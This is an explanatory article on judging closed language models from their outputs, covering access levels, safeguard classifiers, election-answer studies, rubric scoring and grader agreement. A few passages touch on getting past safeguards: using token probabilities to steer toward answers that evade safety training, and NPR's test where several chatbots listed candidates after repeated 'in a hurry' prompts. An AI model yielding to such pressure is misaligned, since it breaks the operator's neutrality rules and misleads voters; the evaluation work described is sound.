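# Evaluating closed language models from their outputs alone

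## What an outside evaluator can see, and what is being tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known services that run on such models. Their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) keep the models on their own computers and sell access to them, so almost everyone who tests one works from outside, by sending questions and judging the answers. A *closed model* is a language model whose developer does not release its weights (the numbers that training produced), so outsiders can use it only through the developer's service.

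Newspapers, universities, hospitals and corporate buyers all evaluate closed models from their outputs alone. The public usually sees the results as a sentence containing a brand name, such as "Claude gets one voting question in three wrong". How far to trust that sentence depends on who judged the answers and against what standard, how many answers there were, and whether anybody could repeat the test a few months later. It also depends on exactly what the brand name refers to, which is not as obvious as it seems.

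### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are often whole short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The answer ends when the software draws a special end marker or the text hits a length limit.

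The *temperature* is a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a user asks for a voter registration deadline, the answer so far ends in "October", and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: 6, 13 and 20, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of 6 rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. At zero, the software by convention always takes the top token. If the true deadline is October 13, a tester who asks once at temperature 1 has about one chance in four of recording a correct answer. At temperature zero, the tester would in principle record the same wrong answer every time.

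*Token probabilities* are those percentages before the draw. Some services return them with the text, usually as logarithms, so a tester can read off the 24% from a single query. A tester who sees only text has to estimate it by asking the question many times and counting the answers.

A *system prompt* is text that whoever runs the service places before the user's message. The model processes both as one input, so the system prompt changes the probabilities of everything that follows without changing the model's weights. People who use a chat app usually do not see it. On Claude.ai, the consumer app for Claude, the system prompts include instructions on political neutrality in every conversation, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). A programmer who queries the same model directly writes a different system prompt or uses none.

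### Four kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three terms from software testing and added a fourth:

- *Black-box access* is the ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. It is enough to run a test set, meaning a fixed list of questions, and mark the answers.
- *Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as token probabilities or some of the model's intermediate computations. An evaluator hunting for a prompt that gets past a model's safety training can use the probabilities as a guide, since they show whether a change of wording has made the forbidden answer likelier even when that answer has not yet appeared.
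- *White-box access* is full access to the weights and to everything the model computes from them. With it an evaluator can fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further, to find out whether a dangerous ability lies dormant beneath its refusals.
- *Outside-the-box access* is information about how the developer made and deployed the system: training data, code, documentation, internal test results. An evaluator who has the training data can check whether the test questions were in it.

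Casper and colleagues also describe *de facto white-box* access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy the weights.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count token probabilities as grey-box access, so a customer of an ordinary commercial service that returns them already has slightly more than black-box access.

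Some forms of black-box access reveal more than others. A developer can let an invited evaluator query a model that it has trained not to refuse, with the safety filters off. That evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs, but learns much more about what the model can do than a member of the public would. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on the released service can hide the model's real abilities from public users. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because a tester cannot study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. The outputs reflect the whole system, which may include much besides the model.

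### Four things a name can refer to

The *weights* are the file of numbers that training produced. When researchers make claims about a model's knowledge or tendencies, they usually mean the weights, which outsiders cannot access if the model is closed.

A *snapshot* is a dated version of a model that the provider says it will keep fixed. The customer cannot inspect the model to confirm this.

An *endpoint* is the named address that a program uses to query a model through the provider's application programming interface (API). The name may refer to one fixed version of the model, called a snapshot, or to whichever version the provider currently prefers. The provider may also run filters behind the endpoint.

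A *chat product* is the app or website that most people mean by "ChatGPT" or "Claude". It combines one or more models with instructions, filters, tools and memory.

Product names and underlying models do not correspond one to one. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that both use the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted for Mythos 5. A tester could therefore get an answer under one name and a refusal under the other. A single name can also cover several models, as the later discussion of Fable 5 shows.

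Whether the endpoint or the app matters depends on who needs the results. A company that wants to put a model inside its own software needs to know how the endpoint behaves with the company's instructions, while a voter needs to know how the app behaves. Results from one apply to the other only to the extent that the differences between them don't change the answers, and nobody can assume that without checking.

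### What a chat product adds

Web search is probably the addition that matters most for questions of fact. A model's training data stop at some date, and without search its answers can't take account of a rule that changed afterwards. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a test of how often its models started a search when users asked about the US midterm elections. Across more than 200 prompts, each in three variations, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. The remaining 5% to 8% of answers had to come from training data. These percentages measure whether a search began, and an answer can still be wrong after one. An evaluator who queries an endpoint without switching search on gets every answer from training data, and so tests something that few users of the app will ever meet.

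Some additions don't change the model's text. When someone on Claude.ai asks about registration or polling places, the app displays a banner that links to TurboVote, a voter-information service of the nonpartisan nonprofit Democracy Works. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* recounts that Anthropic announced an early form of the banner in February 2024, explaining that "our model is not trained frequently enough to provide real-time information". The announcement came after Proof News had run its own test of election answers. A grader who reads only the model's text will miss the banner. The evaluator has to decide whether a wrong deadline counts as a failure when a link to the right one appears above it. An evaluator who tests through the endpoint makes that decision by accident, because the banner isn't part of the output.

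A product with memory carries details from earlier conversations into new ones, so the model may receive different text from two people who type the same words. An evaluator who uses a personal account with many past conversations is testing the product together with that history.

Anthropic's filters are mostly *classifiers*, which it describes as smaller automated AI systems that detect when someone asks the model for something potentially harmful. According to Anthropic's help pages, they run on every user request to Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. They also check memory, files and web search results, and Anthropic warns that content the user never typed can trigger a block.

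When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a different model often answers it. At launch, flagged requests in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 can be set either to refuse flagged requests or to hand them over, and Anthropic blocks some requests, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, without passing them to another model.

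For an evaluator the 5% is a poor guide, because it averages over everything that people do with Fable 5. A test made up of biology questions could trigger the classifiers far more often. If a share *r* of the questions goes to the substitute, the score that the evaluator records is

$$S = (1-r)\,a + r\,b$$

where *a* is the accuracy of Fable 5 on the questions it keeps and *b* the accuracy of the substitute on the questions it takes over. With invented figures of 40% for *r*, 90% for *a* and 60% for *b*, the recorded score is 78%, which is the accuracy of neither model. Nor can the evaluator repair it by dropping the rerouted questions, since the classifiers pick out the ones closest to dangerous knowledge and those may well be the hardest. Dropping them gives the accuracy of Fable 5 on an easier test.

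The substitute has also changed. Anthropic explains in a later post that it is now Opus 5 for biology requests, while flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques still go to Opus 4.8. A biology score under the name Fable 5 could therefore change between two dates even if nobody had altered Fable 5.

Anthropic does at least tell users about the switch with a notice in the app, and its help page says that the reply is labeled with the name of the model that answered. An evaluator who saves this label with each answer can calculate *r* and report the two groups separately. Without the labels, it is hard to tell from the wording which model wrote each answer.

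### A worked case: seven chatbots and the voting rules

In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) was testing how chatbots answered questions about the US midterm elections. Gardner (2026) released interim results on October 26 in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. By then the consultancy Dewey Digital, which carried out the work, had analysed 151,872 answers, with 1,571,181 citations, from seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

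The researchers used the exact wording of Google's top autocomplete suggestions as their questions, so that the test would resemble what voters type. The questions covered likely winners, candidates' backgrounds and platforms, controversies, and voting rules. They included every candidate in 63 close House, Senate and governor's races. From September, the researchers also asked four of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas.

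In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics stated an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed the chance to register on time.

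The headline figure of 14% pools seven products and describes none of them well. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the rates for Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT imply an average of about 7% for the other four. If the researchers had left out Claude and Copilot, the headline figure would have been roughly 8%, with no change in any chatbot. The pooled figure shows that the problem exists, but somebody choosing a chatbot, or deciding which company to complain to, needs the separate rates.

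The dispute arose over those separate rates. The American public broadcaster NPR brought the results to a wide audience on November 2 in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, includes both statements.

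Anthropic's objection is relevant because the endpoint and the app are different. Its force depends on which safeguards were missing. The TurboVote banner would have given a voter somewhere better to look, but it would not have corrected a false date in the text. Instructions to be politically neutral would not have corrected it either, since they contain no dates. Search or a feed of official voting data could have made a real difference. The answers in the study averaged about ten citations each, so at least some of the seven products were clearly drawing on web pages, but that average across all seven does not show what the Claude answers relied on. Aciman used the word "may" and did not claim that Claude.ai would have done better on the same questions, which Anthropic was in a good position to test.

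IFPG's reply also addresses the right question, and if the comparison was sound, it answers most of the objection. But the comparison was internal, and "comparable" can mean several things. To settle the matter, a reader would want to compare error rates from the same questions, sent by both routes over the same days and graded by the same grader. Similar-sounding answers would not be enough, because two answers can match in length, tone and sources but differ on a crucial date.

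Timing is a further difficulty that neither side's statement resolves. Anthropic was changing the product during the month of the sample. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on October 14, described stronger election safeguards. A day later, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported a plan to bring Democracy Works' verified data into the chatbot. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) said that answers on polling places and identification would start later in October. A voter who asked Claude.ai about identification rules on October 5 and one who asked on October 30 may have been using materially different products under the same name.

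The one-in-three figure describes Claude as Dewey Digital queried it in October 2026, partly through an API, with questions from Google's autocomplete. It is decent evidence of what voters saw on Claude.ai early that month, if IFPG's comparison holds up. It is weak evidence about the model's weights, because the same weights with a reliable feed of state deadlines might have produced few of these errors. IFPG didn't need to separate the weights from the rest of the product, since voters use the product as a whole. The figure gives no reason to think that Anthropic's models know less about elections than OpenAI's.

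NPR also ran a small test in which its reporters posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, which often mentioned that the user was "in a hurry", every one except Gemini listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative voter. According to Bot Mutiny, Aciman said that Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its handling of such requests. The same distinction applies here, because such a change alters the product but not the weights. A researcher who queried the endpoint with their own system prompt would see no sign of it.

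Two tests of the same chatbots can produce very different rates because they count different things. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described another study of midterm questions, which found nearly a third of the voting answers incomplete or outdated, more than twice IFPG's 13.9%. An answer that gives the correct registration deadline but omits the identification requirement contains no false statement, so it could pass IFPG's test of stated facts and still count as incomplete in the other study.

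## Turning a criterion into something an answer can pass or fail

The two midterm studies graded voting answers against different criteria. A *criterion* is a stated requirement that an answer or conversation either meets or doesn't. A *rubric* is the set of criteria for a task, with their weights and the rules for adding them up into a score. The *grader* is the person or model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Readers need to see the rubric to really know what a score means.

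### From a broad quality to items that a grader can check

The criterion "gives safe medical advice" is too broad to grade. One doctor might fail an answer for being vague about doses, while another might pass it because it sends the patient to hospital. The usual remedy is to take a specific question and write down what a safe answer must contain and avoid.

Suppose a user reports an hour of chest pain and asks which painkiller to take. An expert might write four items:

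- The answer tells the user to call emergency services now.
- It gives that instruction before any other advice.
- Fault: it suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes.
- Fault: it says that the pain is not coming from the heart.

In *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote pass-or-fail items for questions about Chinese law, following six principles. Each item had to be legally correct, relevant to the question, limited to one requirement, answerable with yes or no, and checkable from the answer alone. Together, the items had to cover the core of a good answer without overlapping. "Conveys appropriate urgency" would break these rules because urgency comes in degrees. So would "tells the user to call emergency services and explains why", since an answer can do one without the other. A grader would have to look up the number to check "gives the correct emergency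 number", but not to check "gives 911".

This work is slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on 872 questions, or $177 each, with three experts working on every question in turn. The finished benchmark has 649 questions and 12,337 items, about 19 per question. To test the rubrics, they graded answers from three models of different sizes from the same family. If a smaller model outscored a larger one, they looked for a defect in the rubric, and they dropped questions that still failed to separate the models. Dropping those questions makes sense for a benchmark meant to rank models, but a hospital checking whether a chatbot is safe would want to keep a question that every model gets wrong.

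Even a careful rubric covers only what its author thought of. An answer could pass all four chest-pain items and still recommend a dangerous dose of aspirin. Passing the items therefore doesn't show that an answer is safe, and the evaluator should publish them so that readers can see what was checked.

### Five ways to grade an answer

*Exact-match scoring* compares the answer with a key. The evaluator asks for the registration deadline and nothing else, and software checks whether the reply is "October 13". This measures whether the model produces the expected answer in the expected form. It costs little and needs no judgment, but it is a poor guide to the quality of longer answers. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading open-ended legal answers, cites an experiment in which help from GPT-4 raised law students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but did not improve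 their essays. Measuring how many words a longer answer shares with a reference answer doesn't work well either. On legal summaries, scores from one such method, ROUGE, had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.21 with experts' scores, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

With *one overall score*, the grader reads the whole answer and gives it, say, 7 out of 10. The score measures a general impression, and graders differ a lot in how much they lower it for a missing fact or a clumsy sentence. Nagl describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts with the model solution but no point scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average.

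*Separate yes/no items* measure which stated requirements an answer meets. Graders agree more on these than on finer scales. Nagl warns that some of this agreement comes from discarding information, because an answer that nearly meets a requirement gets the same "no" as one that ignores it.

*Scaled items* keep that information by letting the grader rate how well the answer meets each requirement, for example from 0 to 4, but graders often choose a level next to the reference level. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a paper on software for rubric grading, had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations on six criteria. On the four scaled criteria, which included helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the reference level 38% to 58% of the time and was within one level of it 85% to 93% of the time.

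These four methods are all *pointwise*, meaning the grader judges each answer on its own. In *pairwise* grading, the grader sees two answers and picks the better one. This measures relative quality and can be surprisingly sensitive. In JudgmentBench, a study that Nagl reviews, practising attorneys graded answers that the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The attorneys' pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. GPT-5.4, used as a grader, also did better with pairs, at 0.38 compared with 0.20.

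That result is a real challenge to rubrics, though Nagl points out that the three levels differed in every respect at once, which made it unusually easy to say which answer was better. Real answers often cover different issues, and one may be better on law and worse on facts. Pairwise grading also doesn't show whether an answer is good enough. If two chatbots both give a deadline that is a week too late, one of them still wins the comparison. Pairwise grading therefore suits a buyer choosing between products better than an election official who wants to know whether either is safe to recommend.

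### Adding the items up

The usual score for a rubric is the points earned divided by the positive points available:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the points for item *i*, negative if the item describes a fault, and $v_i$ is 1 if the grader finds the item in the answer and 0 if not. For an item graded on a scale, $v_i$ can fall in between, such as 0.75 for 3 out of 4. Chen and colleagues use this formula with points from −10 to 10. Rao and Callison-Burch also use it, but set negative results to zero.

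In an invented state, voter registration forms must arrive by October 13, whether submitted online or by mail. A chatbot answers: "Register online by October 13. If you register by mail, your form can arrive up to October 20. The state election office has the details." The answer includes a link to the office.

| Item | Points | In the answer? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives October 13 as the online deadline | 10 | Yes | 10 |
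| Says that a mailed form must arrive by October 13 | 4 | No | 0 |
| Says what identification a new voter needs | 3 | No | 0 |
| Links to the state election office | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Fault: gives a date later than the real deadline | −6 | Yes | −6 |
| Fault: recommends a party or candidate | −5 | No | 0 |

The answer earns 7 of the 20 positive points, a score of 35%. The mistake about mailed forms lowers the total by 10 points, because the answer misses the 4 points for the right date and also loses 6 for the wrong one. The rubric's author may want this double penalty, but should be aware of it. According to Nagl, German examination law forbids examiners from counting one error twice.

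Suppose a second chatbot replies only with the link. It scores 3 out of 20, or 15%, so this rubric ranks it below the answer with the false date, even though a voter who planned to use the mail would be much better off with the link alone. If the author raises the penalty for a late date from 6 to 12, the first answer drops to 5% and the order reverses. The weights depend on the author's judgment about which failures matter most, which no formula can supply.

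Graders also need a way to say that they can't tell. Rao and Callison-Burch's software allows a "cannot assess" verdict, and the evaluator must then decide how to score it. If the grader of the first answer cannot open the link, counting that item as unmet gives 4 out of 20, or 20%, while leaving it out gives 4 out of 17, or 24%.

A more serious weakness of a weighted sum is that many small successes can outweigh one disqualifying error. Nagl reports a Polish study in which a model graded three AI-written legal judgments, using the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. An evaluator can guard against this by adding a rule that certain faults fail the whole answer. With such a rule for late dates, the registration answer would fail.

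Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, uses similar reasoning to judge whether a product is safe for children. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out eight broad principles and a separate list of severe harms, such as facilitating self-harm. The overall rating is not an average, because an average would let strengths elsewhere offset failures in matters of life and death. The current minimum for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis is 95%.

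### How far the rubric can move the score

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALSCOPE*, rewrote a rubric twice and recorded what happened to the scores. They asked 28 models, or versions of models, to argue legal issues taken from real Chinese judgments. A model then graded each answer from 0 to 4 on the relevance of its citations, its obedience to the limits of the task, and the soundness of its argument. A practising lawyer graded 200 of the same answers, so the three versions of the rubric can be compared directly:

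| Version | Model grader's mean | Lawyer's mean |
|---|---|---|
| First checklist | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| Strict version | 56.3 | 75.5 |
| Final version | 71.3 | 75.5 |

Han and colleagues replaced the first version because it was too lenient. Almost 80% of its scores were a 3 or a 4, and the strong models all scored near the top. The strict version deducted too much for ordinary omissions. The final version gives partial credit for usable analysis but caps the score of an answer that is unreadable or argues for the wrong side.

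The same 200 answers scored 20 points lower under the strict version, a larger gap than the 17 points between the largest and smallest Qwen models under the final rubric. The difference between a score of 56 on one benchmark and 77 on another may therefore come entirely from how strictly the answers were graded.

The first, "lenient" checklist came closer to the lawyer's mean than the final version did. Han and colleagues replaced it because it separated strong models poorly, and separating models is a different goal from matching the lawyer's mean. A matching mean also doesn't show that the grader and the lawyers liked the same answers. On 280 answers that two lawyers graded, the correlation between the final automatic scores and the lawyers' scores was only 0.31.

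A single accuracy figure can also hide a grader's failures. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for response length 81% of the time, but it caught 70% of the answers that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long. It did better on factual accuracy, at 87%. That was the only yes/no criterion in the test, and a language model had written both the conversations and the reference labels, so the result doesn't prove that yes/no criteria are easier in general.

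The wording of a criterion seems to affect how much graders disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch also had two models grade reports from AI research tools against 931 yes/no items. The graders disagreed on about 28% of the items that involved critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those that involved listing things or going into depth. Under the same rubric, OpenAI's research tool scored 62% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader and 77% when Gemini 3 Flash was.

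### One pass or item by item?

Once the rubric exists, somebody has to decide how a model grader should work through it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research group RAND, compared five methods:

- *Single rubric*: the grader receives the whole rubric in one request and returns a score.
- *List of items*: the grader gives a yes or no on one item per request, and software adds up the results.
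- *Metaprompting*: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- *Criteria decomposition*: a model splits the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and software tunes their weights on artificial examples.
- *Prompt optimization*: a program called DSPy searches for better wording, also using artificial examples.

They tried these on four sets of material that experts had already graded: school essays, answers to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Five models served as graders. They measured the average gap between each model's scores and the experts', rescaled to make the four sets comparable.

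With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the single rubric's error on the harmful requests was 10% of the scale, compared with 24% for decomposition, 44% for metaprompting and 47% for DSPy. On the DNA records, its error was 4%, compared with 9% for the list of items. The essays are weaker evidence for the single rubric, since it, decomposition and metaprompting all had errors of about 13%.

RAND's main claim is that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure compares stronger graders with weaker ones, all using the single rubric, so it mostly shows that better models make better graders. The case for simplicity rests on comparisons of the five methods on the same grader, such as GPT-4.1. In a small pilot, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric also did at least as well as three non-expert humans, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

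The biology questions gave a more mixed result. Each had its own list of 1 to 22 items, and the better method depended on the grader:

| Grader | Error, single rubric | Error, list of items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

The three smaller models did better with one item at a time, and the two larger ones did better with the whole list. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku's is large. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to track many requirements at once. All five graders are well behind the best current models, which may handle long lists in one pass even more easily than the two larger graders did, but there is no way to confirm that from RAND's data.

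Nagl's review appears to contradict this. It concludes that a rubric written for the individual task, often as separate yes/no items, improves agreement between model and human grades more than anything else. In one of the studies it covers, adding the sample solution and the grading scheme raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal-law exams and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public-law exams, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the study used only 87 scripts, and the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

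The two mostly don't conflict, because Nagl is mainly concerned with what the rubric contains, and Dev and colleagues with how the grader applies it. In the biology test, the "single rubric" was a list of items that experts had written for each question, and RAND changed only whether the grader took them together or one at a time. Nagl also reports that on four American law exams, GPT-5's grades were closer to the professors' when it used their rubrics, but scoring each element separately brought no further improvement. Nagl finds that rubrics written by models are worse than those written by experts, which is consistent with the poor results of RAND's metaprompting and decomposition.

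RAND and Nagl differ over the purpose of a grade. RAND measured how close the total came to the experts' total. Nagl starts from the law of examinations, under which a candidate is entitled to reasons and can contest them. A company whose chatbot is accused of giving wrong deadlines has a similar interest. It can confirm or refute "gives October 20 as the date for mailed forms" in a minute, but it can't check a bare "35%". An evaluator with a strong grader can probably get both a total close to the experts' and reasons that can be checked, by sending the whole list in one request and asking for a verdict and a supporting quotation on every item. Software should then do the addition, since Nagl notes that models get sums wrong.

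### Criteria that resist a simple verdict

When experts disagree about whether an answer passes, the cause is sometimes a gap in the rubric, and the remedy is to write the missing rule. Nagl describes a Thai study in which three examiners graded bar-exam essays. Their agreement was 0.36 overall, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit.

Other disputes remain even after everyone has read the same rule. Where the Thai rules gave no guidance, 22 of 26 model graders gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which Nagl considers defensible. An evaluator who takes a majority vote among experts and then has a model do the grading loses the minority view at both steps. It is often better to reward the reasoning than the conclusion. Doctors may disagree about whether a healthy 45-year-old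 should have a certain screening test, but agree that a good answer explains its main benefit and main risk. If no such item can be written, the evaluator can report the criterion as disputed and leave it out of the pass rate.

Some criteria apply to a whole conversation. In NPR's small test of voting advice, all five chatbots met the criterion "declines to recommend a candidate" in their first reply, but only Gemini met it throughout the conversation. The rubric has to state how much of the conversation counts and whether one lapse is enough to fail.

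The hardest cases are those where the evidence is not in the text. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect a possible crisis. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes how its Youth AI Safety Institute tested these protections with more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after.

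Part of the test used ordinary text criteria. Before grading any answers, three psychiatrists marked 201 of 390 mental-health prompts as calling for a crisis resource, so the answers could not influence the standard. The share of replies to those 201 prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. The share that offered any resource, including a referral to a professional, fell from 77% to 74%, while the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Whether the product got worse or better therefore depends on the criterion. The Institute did not calculate how often its graders agreed, and it acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

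The testers could not tell from the replies whether a parent had received an alert, so they created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent account, and watched for messages to the parent. Posing as teenagers, they said explicitly that they were in crisis, but no alerts arrived in any of the conversations, which lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

The Institute's wider tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. Before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. Two alerts after the launch came within an hour. OpenAI's target is one hour, so only the two later alerts pass a criterion that includes the target, while all four pass the criterion "the parent receives an alert".

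OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). It had also told the Institute, which shared a draft before publication, that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. The Institute found from its records that some test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. Writing from inside the Institute, Fowler says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that failures also occurred well after the first three hours.

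OpenAI's point about the three hours holds for accounts that the testers had only just linked. A missing alert on such an account shows a delay in activation, which parents would want to know about, but it isn't evidence that the system fails to recognize a crisis. The accounts linked for longer are better evidence, but the Institute doesn't say in its note how many there were. The Institute infers that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, but the accounts that produced alerts had also existed for weeks, so the test can't separate the effect of that history from the effect of account age. A better comparison would use accounts that testers had linked weeks earlier and used only for homework before the first disclosure.

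## How often graders are wrong, and how to correct a score for it

Even with a good rubric, a grader can pass an answer that breaks a criterion or fail one that meets it. To find out how often this happens, evaluators ask experts to judge some of the answers it has graded. An expert's verdict on an answer is its *reference label*, and the answers with reference labels form the *human-labelled sample*.

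### Measuring a grader's errors

Suppose an election official checks 100 chatbot answers about registration deadlines and finds 90 right and 10 wrong. A model grader passes all 90 right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones.

*Percentage agreement* is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, here 92%. That is only slightly higher than the 90% a grader would have scored by passing every answer.

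*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall pass rates but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The official passes 90% of the answers and the grader passes 98%, so $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.884, and kappa is only 0.31.

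*Sensitivity* is the share of truly passing answers that the grader passes, and *specificity* is the share of truly failing answers that it fails. This grader has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 20%. The low specificity should worry the official, because the grader passes eight out of ten wrong deadlines.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model graders on three standard sets of reference labels in *Reliability without Validity*. In MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chatbot answers, the graders agreed with them 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance can't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called equal. Interpreting a figure like "85% agreement"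 therefore requires knowing which pairs the evaluator counted and how much agreement chance would have given.

### A check against attorneys

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that can search the web and case law on 413 legal research questions. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every item in its rubric and its citations pass a check. One model, GPT-5.4, does all the grading, so the researchers first compared it and two other candidate models with practising attorneys. Three attorneys and the three models each judged 341 rubric items, taken from 45 answers to 15 questions. The attorneys' majority verdict was the reference label.

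| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 90% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 85% | 90% |

The "wrongly passed" and "wrongly failed" columns are shares of all 341 items. The last two columns follow from those shares and the attorneys' own pass rate of 67.7%.

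These data support only the claim that the models grade these items roughly as well as an attorney does. All three models had a higher kappa than the attorneys' 0.644, but the attorneys' figure compares one attorney with another, while the models' figures compare each model with the majority, which is less noisy than a single attorney's vote. With three attorneys voting yes or no, their pairwise agreement of 83.4% implies that an attorney matched the majority about 92% of the time on average, more often than any model did. That 92% is inflated, however, because each attorney's own vote helped to form the majority.

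Gemini had the highest kappa, but Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were better balanced. When an evaluator averages over items, a wrong pass and a wrong fail cancel out. Gemini made more than three wrong fails for every wrong pass, so it passed 61% of the items, compared with 66% for GPT-5.4 and 68% for the attorneys.

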